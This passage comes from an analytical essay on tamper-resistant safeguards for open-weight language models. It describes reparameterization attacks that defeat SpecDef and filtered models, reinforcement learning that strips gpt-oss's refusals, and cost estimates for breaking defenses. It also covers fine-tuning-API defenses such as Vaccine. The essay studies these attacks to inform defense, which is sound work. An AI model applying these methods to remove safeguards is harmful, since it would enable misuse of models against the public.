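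Setting α too low can help the attacker. On a model with 20 billion parameters, an ordinary attack needed 580 steps at the lowest learning rate. With α at 1,000, runs reached the attacker's target or broke down after 16 steps on average, and the average final score was above the target. Larger gradients speed up training as long as they don't make it break down. With α at 10,000, every run broke down. A developer therefore has to find the right α for each model by experiment, and an attacker who can partly reduce it may be better off than if the developer had done nothing.

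SpecDef also blocks all training, including harmless training. Of the conditions for immunization, it offers resistance and stability but not trainability, which is much of the reason people want open weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later work could limit the effect to particular kinds of data.

### The price of undoing it

An attacker who recognizes SpecDef can combine each treated layer with the extra layer that compensates for it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this, but they had found a more general attack that works without spotting the extra layers, so they didn't try to disguise them.

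Their limit theorem concerns a network of n layers in which the largest singular value of any weight matrix is M. By adding at most (k − 1)n layers, an attacker can reduce the largest value to

$$M^{1/k}$$

and keep the model's outputs the same. The reason is simple arithmetic, since one stretch by M equals k smaller stretches in a row. If M is 1,000,000, then k = 2 replaces it with two stretches of 1,000, and k = 3 replaces it with three of 100. For a network with 32 layers, that means adding up to 32 layers in the first case and up to 64 in the second. The model grows in proportion to k, while the inflated value falls to its k-th root.

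This is a bad bargain for the defender. Suppose training works again once the largest value is below some tolerable level m. The attacker needs

$$k \ge \frac{\ln M}{\ln m}$$

so a defender who squares M, from a million to a trillion, only doubles the k that the attacker needs.

Rosati and colleagues checked this by treating one layer of Llama 3.1 and then attacking it with different numbers of added layers. The table shows the remaining inflation (α to the power 1/k) and the training result for each attack. The untreated model needed 80 steps.

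| Layers added | α = 100,000 | α = 1,000,000 | α = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000: broke down | 1,000,000: broke down | 1,000,000,000: broke down |
| 1 | 316: recovered in 130 steps | 1,000: broke down | 31,623: broke down |
| 2 | 46: recovered in 80 steps | 100: recovered in 100 steps | 1,000: broke down |
| 3 | 18: recovered in 30 steps | 32: recovered in 30 steps | 178: recovered in 30 steps |

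Runs succeeded whenever the remaining factor was 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more, so the tolerable level for this layer lies between those values. A billionfold inflation lasted only until the attacker added a third layer.

Treating the whole network increases the resources an attack needs, because moderate stretches in many layers multiply together. Rosati and colleagues tried this on a model with 360 million parameters, which SpecDef enlarged to 876 million. Undoing an inflation of 100,000 took a model about four times larger than the treated one, and undoing 1,000,000 took about six times as many parameters. For 10,000,000, they report a tenfold increase, but their total of 4.99 billion parameters is 5.7 times the size of the treated model, and memory use rose by the same factor. Each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases matter little for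 a model this small, but an attacker who could barely fit a very large model into memory before might not manage one several times the size.

### What the theorems cover

The limit theorem assumes a feed-forward network, which passes data through a sequence of weight matrices with simple functions between them. Rosati and colleagues say it extends to other common architectures under mild technical conditions. The theorem sets an upper limit on the resources an attacker needs, so there may be attacks that need fewer, though they doubt it.

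A companion theorem extends the result from SpecDef to the class of methods that can make the curvature as high as the developer likes without changing the model's outputs. If the training data is bounded and the functions between the weight matrices don't amplify their inputs much, any such method must work through the weight matrices, so the attacker can undo it in the same way.

In places, Rosati and colleagues go further and conclude that any method which maximizes the attacker's training time is open to this attack. That conclusion also depends on their survey of ways to slow training, where they dismiss traps and distance from the solution by citing earlier results, leaving only curvature. The survey is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that no other way exists. The companion theorem also doesn't cover methods that slow training by a fixed amount, such as fiftyfold, but can't increase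 the slowdown at will.

There is a more important gap. SpecDef leaves the model's function unchanged, so a version of the same model that trains quickly always exists, and the attacker only has to get back to it or close to it. If a developer releases a model that never had the dangerous knowledge, the attacker has no such version to return to.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering means leaving dangerous material out of the data a model is first trained on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists curating training data among the ways to make open models more tamper resistant. The main evidence for this comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that were identical except for the filtering.

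O'Brien and colleagues had another language model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on sensitive biology. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. A weaker version sent suspicious documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which let some back in. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability, though the researchers caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

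A model that knows nothing about biosecurity can score 46 percent on WMDP's biosecurity questions by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions, out of 1,273, that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2 percent and the strongly filtered one 34.7 percent, while random guessing would score 25 percent. The gap looks modest partly because the unfiltered model did not know much about the subject either.

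They then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents about sensitive biology for two epochs, up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, while the best earlier safeguards had lasted only several hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of sensitive biology.

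O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the dangerous data is more likely to be the bottleneck. They also stress that their attacks give only a lower limit on how much an attacker could recover.

Filtering also can't stop someone from supplying the missing information at run time. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models used it well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no safeguard they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. They point out that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without the model.

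### Other ways to keep a model ignorant

A developer who has trained a model on dangerous material can try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning costs far less than training again from scratch, but it is much less durable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning has tended to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods.

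Distillation is a compromise between the two. The developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, but only on filtered data, hoping that the dangerous knowledge doesn't carry over. O'Brien and colleagues cite Lee and others, who tried this with models of up to 500 million parameters. They found that it withstood attacks of up to 500 steps, but the scale is too small to draw many conclusions about current models.

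False knowledge might also be harder to overwrite than no knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the results into the final stage of pretraining. These documents seemed to slow the attack slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' scores before any attack. The researchers attribute the higher scores to better guessing, because even wrong text about biology made the models more familiar with the subject.

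Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior. When Maini and others filtered toxic text out of pretraining, the resulting models weren't consistently harder to attack by fine-tuning, and some were easier to attack with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference is how much a model has to learn. A particular laboratory technique appears in few documents, and a model that isn't trained on them can't work it out from the rest. Rudeness or a willingness to help with anything requires no precise facts, and a model can pick it up from almost any large body of text. If this is right, filtering can't replace refusal training, and an attacker who wants a model that will help with anything, rather than one with rare expertise, still gets most of what they want.

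### The same filtered model, rescaled

In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which shares several authors with SpecDef, challenged the result on the original models. It compared the strongly filtered model with the unfiltered one, before and after rescaling their attention layers in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged. This is the same kind of reparameterization that weakened IMMA and CLAMP, and it takes one pass over part of the weights, with no data or training. The researchers then trained each version on biosecurity questions and tested it on 100 others. The figures are averages over three runs.

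| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn fast | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, the rescaled filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one, scoring 69.3 percent compared with 68.9. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it look more resistant than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the dangerous text. The paper concludes that the tamper resistance of the filtered models is simply an artifact "of the parameterization chosen to represent the model."

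The experiment is too small to support such a strong conclusion. It used three runs per version, 293 updates and about 1,172 questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of scientific text. Learning to answer quiz questions is also a different task from learning biology by training on papers. The researchers checked accuracy only every 25 updates, so the difference in speed between the two models as released, 125 updates compared with 150, is a single interval, and the attack barely reproduced the slowness that the researchers wanted to explain.

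The new questions are a better test of knowledge because a model can partly memorize the training questions. On the new questions, some of the advantage of filtering survived. The gap between the two models as released was 14.7 points, and rescaling the filtered model reduced it to 6. That is six of the 100 test questions, and the filtered model's results varied by about 5 points between runs, so the remaining gap could be real or due to chance. The test also included the questions that a model can answer from the options alone, so some of the improvement may come from learning shortcuts.

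The comparison is also uneven, because the paper reports no attempt to speed up the unfiltered model, which an attacker could presumably try too. By the paper's own standard, a fair test of filtering would compare the fastest version of each model. If rescaling also sped up the unfiltered model, the gap might reappear.

Even so, the experiment gives good reason to doubt the figure of 10,000 steps as a measure of what filtering achieves. The learning-rate tests by Rosati and colleagues also support that doubt. The filtered model whose protection failed after 126 steps at the highest rate was still below 48 percent after 510 steps at a third of that rate. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between those two, so the rate alone probably doesn't explain the difference between 126 and 10,000 steps. The choice of training data and test questions may matter more.

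Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, published a broader paper on open-weight risks in August 2026, two months before the challenge, so it doesn't address the challenge. The quickest way to settle the matter would be to repeat the original attack on scientific text with both models rescaled to learn as fast as possible.

### Why ignorance doesn't guarantee slow learning

The mathematical part of *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* examines whether a developer could ever prove that a model resists retraining by showing that the model contains no information about the harmful task. This analysis doesn't depend on those runs.

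The paper measures this with mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing gives no information about another. It applies the measure to both weights and representations. A filtered model's weights have zero mutual information with the excluded dataset if training used neither that dataset nor anything that depended on it. A model's representation, the internal numbers from which it produces an answer, has zero mutual information with the correct answers if nobody could use those numbers to do better than guessing.

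Neither is enough, and the counterexample has one weight. The input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model's output is ax. At release a is 0, so the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

which is the same curve as at the start of this section. One step of size 1 takes a from 0 to 1, and the model answers perfectly. It never saw a harmful example before the attack, and its weights revealed nothing. It could learn so quickly because its input already had the right form.

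The same model can be written with two weights, so that the output is abx. The releases a = 0, b = 1 and a = 0, b = 0 both give an output of 0 and contain equally little information, so information content can't show that they train differently. From the first, one step of gradient descent on a and b makes the model perfect. From the second, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, though an attacker could escape by changing one by hand.

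More generally, suppose that a developer promises C(I) steps of resistance on the basis of the information I alone. Reparameterization leaves I unchanged, so the promise has to hold for every version $T_g\theta$ of the model that gives the same outputs:

$$C(I) \le \inf_g\;\tau^{\epsilon}(T_g\theta;\mathcal{A})$$

As before, τ is the number of steps the attack protocol $\mathcal{A}$ needs to bring its loss down to ε. The guaranteed τ can be no higher than the τ of the fastest version, which is one step for a class of models that includes the counterexample.

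The order of the training data can also change the speed of an attack while the information stays the same. In another of the paper's constructions, a model sees one harmful example and many harmless ones. Each harmless example that follows the harmful one shrinks its effect on the output, but a trace remains in the weights, and anyone with exact access to them can still recover the example. In experiments with a small language model, the later the relevant data came in training, the faster the model tended to relearn it.

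An unlearning experiment on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, tested how much of this holds outside the constructions. The researchers taught the model to tell two news topics apart, then removed that ability until it did little better than guessing. Relearning took 252 steps on average. They tested a rescaling that left the outputs unchanged on one of the three trained copies, and it cut relearning from 280 steps to 25.

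In a control run, a pretrained copy that had never been taught to sort the news reached the same standard in about 75 steps, while a randomly initialized one failed to reach it within 1,000. The pretrained copy was much worse at the other topics, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that the speed comes mostly from general language ability, and that a model can learn something quickly without having known it before.

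Filtering can still be useful because, according to the paper, it may leave the attacker with more to learn. But the absence of information cannot by itself guarantee that the safeguard will hold.

### Three claims of different strength

The evidence differs a great deal between the claims that current methods fail, that one class of methods must fail, and that all methods must fail. A theorem about one class does not establish the last claim.

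In experiments, current methods fail against a determined attacker with open weights, and this finding is well supported for the defenses that outside groups have attacked. Most of the tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. There is much less evidence for the most capable open models, because developers rarely publish such tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which the developer reported harmful fine-tuning tests done before release. We can't infer from experiments on current methods whether a future method would also fail.

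Under the assumptions described above, a proof shows that any method must fail if it keeps a model's outputs the same and slows training by raising the model's curvature without limit. An attacker can get around such a method, but still has to train a larger model to do so. Rosati and colleagues regard this as ruling out security against well-funded attackers such as states, while leaving an obstacle for people with little skill or computing power. The proof does not cover data filtering or any method that changes what the model knows.

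Nobody has proved that every safeguard fixed before release must fail. But an attacker with unlimited resources can discard the released weights and train a dangerous model from scratch, so no safeguard can provide strong resistance against that attacker. Rosati and colleagues therefore exclude such attackers from their threat model. The important question is how close a safeguard can bring the effort of an attack to the effort of training from scratch. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* was far below that limit, using about 34 processor-hours when training each model took about 15,600. Even complete resistance to it would show only that an attacker needs more than about 0.2 percent of the original training effort.

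There is an informal argument that the cost of an attack will always stay far below that limit. People want open models because they learn new tasks quickly, and much of what a model needs for dangerous biology it also needs for medicine. A model that learns medicine easily will therefore probably learn dangerous biology easily too. The linear models that Zheng and colleagues studied give this some support, since the defender couldn't separate two tasks whose data lined up perfectly. Data from real tasks rarely line up that well, but it is unknown how much room this gives a defender in a large language model.

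Proving that a safeguard holds would be harder than proving that one attack is slow. The proof would have to show a limit on the progress an attacker can make along every path training could take, under every parameterization the attacker could use. It would also have to cover attackers who never train the model and instead supply dangerous information at run time. Rosati and colleagues suggest hardware checks and forms of encryption that restrict what a person can compute with the weights. These would take away some of the attacker's control over training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls work on mathematically verifiable security limits for models promising, but notes that nobody has yet demonstrated them at the scale of the most capable models.

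## Does making an attack slower or costlier count as protection?

The best reply to the objection against vaccinating models is that a defense doesn't need to be perfect if breaking it takes more time or money than most attackers have. Testing laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they withstand a burglar with tools. A safe that lasts 30 minutes is worth buying if the guards arrive in 20.

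Weak resistance requires only that a defense make an attack slower or more expensive. This standard is useful because attackers differ in skill and resources. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts them into four groups: ordinary users, who run whatever they can download; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors with the means of a model developer. A defense that only the last two groups could break might still stop most of the people who would misuse a model. Delay also helps by giving software companies time to fix vulnerabilities and DNA suppliers time to start checking orders.

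No guards arrive when someone attacks open weights, however. The attacker stops only when the attack costs more than they are willing to spend.

### What the attacker pays, and for what

An attacker's budget is the most they will spend, in money, time and skilled work, on a model that does the harmful task well enough. Breaking an immunized model costs

$$C_{\text{break}} = r\,s\,h\,p + D + W$$

where r is the number of training runs, s the steps in each run, h the processor-hours per step and p the price of a processor-hour. D is the cost of the data and W the cost of the skilled work. Immunization mainly raises s. It can also raise r, if the attacker has to try many settings to find one that works.

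The attacker also has alternatives, and will take the cheapest:

$$C = \min\,(C_{\text{break}},\; C_{\text{other}},\; C_{\text{distill}},\; C_{\text{scratch}})$$

$C_{\text{other}}$ is the cost of using a different open model, and $C_{\text{scratch}}$ is the cost of training one from scratch. $C_{\text{distill}}$ is the cost of distillation, which means training an undefended model on a capable model's answers. The newly trained model has none of the original's defenses, but if the original refuses dangerous questions or can't answer them, it passes on only its general ability. Casper and colleagues list distillation among the attacks that nobody has yet properly tested against tamper-resistant training. Once breaking the model costs more than any one of these alternatives, raising that cost further adds no protection.

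We can estimate the cost of an attack from the one that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models, which took 10,000 steps and about 34 processor-hours on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. We assume that a rented processor costs $2.50 an hour, and leave out data and skilled work for now. For distillation, we assume 1 billion tokens of answers at $1 per million, and an undefended model of the same size to train on them.

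| What the attacker does | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a model that gives way after 100 steps | 0.34 | $0.85 |
| Breaks a model that lasts 10,000 steps | 34 | $85 |
| Tries 40 different training configurations of 10,000 steps each | 1,360 | $3,400 |
| Distills a capable model into an undefended one | 113 | about $1,300 |
| Trains an equal model from scratch | 15,600 | $39,000 |
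| Downloads a comparable model that someone has already altered | 0 | $0 |

A hundredfold increase in resistance raises the cost of a single run from less than a dollar to $85. Casper and colleagues similarly say that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A run would cost $1 million only if the model resisted for about 118 million steps, but beyond about 4.6 million steps, training the model from scratch would be cheaper.

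A defense could add more to the cost of an attack on a larger model. A step costs roughly ten times as much on a model with ten times as many parameters, so 10,000 steps would cost about $850. Training from scratch also costs far more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. If a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is 3.4 million processor-hours, or about $8.5 million, without counting failed runs, data or salaries. Existing defenses add very little of the cost they could, since the best of them last only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them.

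Data and skilled work may matter more than computing. A month of a good engineer's time costs more than any of the attacks in the table. Someone who only wants to remove refusals can find suitable public data, but someone who wants rare laboratory expertise has to find the right documents and judge which are correct. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how large an obstacle this is. If it is large, the cost argument is much stronger for rare knowledge than for refusals.

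### One attacker pays and everyone else downloads

All of these are costs of producing an altered model, and the attacker needs to pay them only once. If N people use the result, the average cost per person is

$$\frac{C_{\text{break}}}{N} + c$$

where c is the cost of downloading and running the model. Suppose that a much better defense raises the cost of an attack to $50,000, and that 20,000 people download the result. The attack then costs $2.50 per user. In practice the users don't pay even that, because whoever carried out the attack usually gives the model away. The defender therefore has to deter everyone who is both able to break the model and willing to share it. Deterring the average attacker isn't enough.

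Many people publish models whose safety training has been deliberately removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that at least 1,055 accounts published 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Users, most of whom had not published the originals, then compressed and repackaged these models to run on ordinary computers, which added 8,164 copies. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. If Hugging Face removes an original, the copies remain available in other accounts and on other sites.

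Companies also pay for such work. One commissioned an altered model for its commercial service, and other users made 73 repackaged copies of it. The skilled work can also be done once and then automated. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original altered models a month until November 2025, when a program that automates the work became popular, and about 338 a month after that.

Altered models are still a tiny part of what people share. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on February 28, 2026. The originals and copies, plus 547 models made by merging altered models with others, make up less than half a percent of these repositories. Some altered models are popular, though. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which used a different search, found 11,598 altered models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Only about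 8 percent had more than 10,000 downloads, so a few very popular models raise the average.

These counts are limited evidence against immunization. 10a Labs searched for keywords and had a language model sort the results, so the totals are approximate. Almost all the altered models presumably began with ordinary safety training, which is easy to remove. The counts therefore show how readily people share altered models, but give little indication of how many people would try to break a strong defense. They also cover only models whose refusals were removed, and attackers who train a model on scarce weapons data may be less willing to share the model.

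A finding from 10a Labs supports the argument that making an attack slower or costlier counts as protection. It found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use altered models, and classified 25 percent of them as explicitly malicious. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. That growth began before the surge in altered models, as such models were becoming easier to install. Small inconveniences evidently matter to ordinary users. But this inconvenience came from how people distribute models, and a defense in the original weights does nothing to restore it once a convenient altered copy exists.

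### Is there herd immunity for models?

Vaccination also protects people who have not had the vaccine. Suppose that each infected person would infect $R_0$ others in a population without immunity, and that a share v of the population is immune. Each case then leads, on average, to

$$R = R_0(1-v)$$

new cases. When R is below 1, outbreaks die out. If $R_0$ is 5, this happens once more than 80 percent of people are immune, and the rest benefit because the infection rarely reaches them.

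Models don't infect one another, and attackers don't come across them at random. An attacker looks for the most capable model that they can alter. If $a_i$ is the ability of model i, and U is the set of open models without a working defense, the attacker gets

$$A = \max_{i\in U} a_i$$

Immunizing 99 of 100 equally capable models doesn't reduce the capability available to the attacker, who can use the remaining one. Even if each of ten comparable models had a defense with a 90 percent chance of holding, and the defenses failed independently, the chance that all ten would hold is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent.

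The two kinds of immunity also protect different people. A vaccine protects the person who receives it, even if nobody else is vaccinated. Immunizing a model is meant to protect the people an attacker would harm, and they are exposed to every open model at once.

Attackers have comparable models to choose from. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between December 2025 and February 2026, three Chinese companies released the open models DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, which scored 146.5, 148.2 and 146.6. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in each score. If one of the companies had immunized its model perfectly, an attacker could have used either of the others with almost no loss of capability.

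Immunization could still hold attackers back if every developer of the most capable open models used it and none of the defenses failed. Attackers would then have to use the best unprotected model, and the benefit would be the difference in ability between that model and the protected ones. This benefit would last until somebody released an unprotected model as capable as the protected ones.

The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how quickly developers catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers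 haven't seen, and suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make them look worse than they are. A delay of four to eight months would be useful if people used it to prepare, but it is much shorter than the years of protection that many vaccines give.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

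A developer who expects attackers to remove every safeguard can ask how dangerous the model would be afterwards. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by attacking the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. By the estimate above, the computing for such training would cost about $8.5 million, so this attacker might lack the expertise to do it more than the money.

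They first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell close to zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a test system to find hidden text.

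They compared the results with those of three open models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats or significantly increases other existing routes to severe harm. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test, and the extra training hardly helped. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

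OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released it. According to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, people have since published hundreds of versions without safeguards, as the tests assumed they would.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models, so their comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But their training dataset was fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, so a better attack might have produced a more capable model.

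Outsiders could check only part of the reasoning. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. The review covered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counts nine as adopted. One of the most urgent was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them.

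OpenAI's case for release depended on what the model could do, not on any defense in its weights. That argument works only while open models stay below the dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High, and say developers will then need methods that block harmful fine-tuning, such as TAR. At that point, a defense that costs $85 to break would be a poor substitute for a lack of dangerous ability.

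They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing models. If six successive releases each raise attackers' ability by 3 percent, every developer can call its contribution small, but the total increase is 19 percent.

### What the 2026 proposals ask of developers

Casper and colleagues want developers to test open models against the full range of changes users can make, and to publish the results. They also recommend finding better ways to trace an altered model back to its source, and releasing models in stages so that a developer can watch how people use a model before giving up control of it.

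*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI with the Chinese model developer Z.AI, turns similar ideas into a procedure. Before release, the developer estimates the worst that a well-resourced attacker could do with the weights and compares it with what people can already do with other tools. Auditors get full access to the weights. If the data, training methods or the model's tools change materially, the developer retests the affected parts. Because nobody can take back released weights, the developer should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

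The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. A safeguard that attackers can remove cheaply therefore can't qualify a model for the green zone.

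Developers other than OpenAI have rarely reported such tests. Casper and colleagues also found no mention of training for tamper resistance in the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. The researchers note that developers may have done work they didn't report.

There is less evidence about releases in late 2026. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 that August, it cited the risk of misuse and let selected security partners evaluate the model first. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations, rather than publishing everything on the first day as before. But the framework's account of the release, which Z.AI helped write, doesn't cover whether anyone fine-tuned the model to make it as harmful as possible.

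### The case for releasing weights

Withholding a model also means losing the benefits of open weights. With open weights, researchers can study a model's internal workings and check the developer's claims. Hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Defenders can inspect and modify the same models that attackers use. Ordinary use far exceeds what 10a Labs counted. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models, which people downloaded more than 3 billion times between November 2023 and March 2026.

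Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions can move risk instead of reducing it. If people can't get capable models openly, some will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unapproved tools that nobody audits. Countries without the hardware to train their own models would also depend more on a few foreign companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centers, and 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. Closed models with fine-tuning APIs can also be attacked, in one case for less than $0.20.

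Much of Gomes's evidence for displacement is indirect. It concerns export controls on chips and employees who use prohibited AI tools at work, and neither shows what happens when a developer withholds a particular set of weights. The argument about dependence is more convincing, because few countries could train a replacement. Gomes proposes controls built into the hardware that runs the models, and does not defend unrestricted release.

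Attackers' access to other models defeats herd immunity, and it also weakens the case for withholding any single model. If they can already download an equally capable one, withholding another protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. This reasoning fails for a model that is clearly more dangerous than anything already available. Its developer would in effect be supplying the first unprotected copy, since on present evidence immunization would add between a few dollars and a few thousand dollars to an attacker's cost of making one. Staged access is a better choice for such a model because the developer can still change its mind.

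## Do closed fine-tuning APIs keep the comparison intact?

A closed fine-tuning API lets customers adapt a model without access to its weights. Suppose Heron's developer runs such a service, and a law firm orders a version that summarizes contracts. The firm uploads 1,000 examples, 200 of which are dangerous requests paired with helpful answers. Someone at the firm may have added them on purpose, or the firm may have collected them by accident.

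### One job, from upload to shutdown

The provider has some control over every stage of the job.

| Stage | What the customer decides | What the provider decides | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | Which examples to upload | Which examples to reject | Nobody screens the data |
| Objective and settings | Which of the available options to use | Which options exist, the optimizer and the starting weights | The attacker decides everything |
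| Added safety examples | Nothing | Whether to add them, and how many | The attacker leaves them out |
| Testing of the result | Nothing | Which tests to run, and what counts as a pass | The attacker tests for success |
| Monitoring in use | Which requests to send | What to log, filter or block | Nobody monitors |
| Withdrawal | Whether to stop using the model | Whether and when to shut it down | Nobody can withdraw the model |

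Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) assume in *Antibody* that the provider fully controls training, but commercial services give customers some of that control. OpenAI lets customers choose between supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They can also set the number of epochs and scale the learning rate. In the method described in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer also writes the grader, a program that scores the model's answers, and OpenAI's algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

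A customer can influence the objective and the learning rate, two of the choices that matter most in attacks on open weights. But the provider still runs the training code, so it can cap the learning rate, refuse a grader that rewards harmful answers, or stop offering an option that causes trouble.

The provider can also repair the model after training, and Nguyen and colleagues list several methods for doing so. Safe LoRA, for example, moves the newly trained weights back toward a region that preserves safe behavior, and Antidote removes weights that it identifies as harmful. An attacker with open weights would skip this step.

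### The customer as a pathogen

The law firm is in much the same position as a pathogen, which doesn't choose how the host's cells respond. The firm's 200 harmful examples enter a training process that Heron's developer designed and can change while the job is running. The table comparing vaccination with model immunization had no single entry for who runs the defense afterwards, but with a closed API, the provider runs it.

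The comparison fits best when a customer uploads harmful data by accident, because that customer isn't trying to get past any defense. A malicious customer can choose examples with the defense in mind.

Some of the provider's powers also have little to do with immunity. Rejecting data before training is more like washing hands, and an immune system has no counterpart to shutting off the model. The closest counterpart to an immune response is how the training process handles a harmful example that has already got in. Antibody changes that process, while *Vaccine* and Booster only prepare the model for it.

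### *Vaccine*: holding the representations steady

Huang and colleagues began by asking why a few harmful examples undo safety training. They ran the same safety examples through a model before and after a customer's fine-tuning and measured how far the model's internal representations had moved. The representations moved further as the amount of harmful data in the customer's training set increased. They call this "harmful embedding drift" and suggest that it causes the damage, because the shifted representations may no longer carry the right information about the request. The drift and the loss on the safety examples began to rise at roughly the same point in training, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove that one caused the other.

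If drift is the problem, a provider can prepare for it by disturbing the representations during safety training and teaching the model to refuse anyway. In slightly simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta,\epsilon}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of N harmful requests and $y_i$ is a safe answer to it. The model $f_{\theta,\epsilon}$ has a disturbance ε added to the output of its layers, and ρ limits the total size of that disturbance. The objective has the same min-max form as many release-time methods, but it uses the worst disturbance instead of the worst simulated attack. Unlike most of those methods, *Vaccine* needs no examples of harmful answers.

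Finding the worst disturbance exactly would take too long, so Huang and colleagues use an approximation. With $e_l$ for the representation at layer l, the disturbance at that layer is

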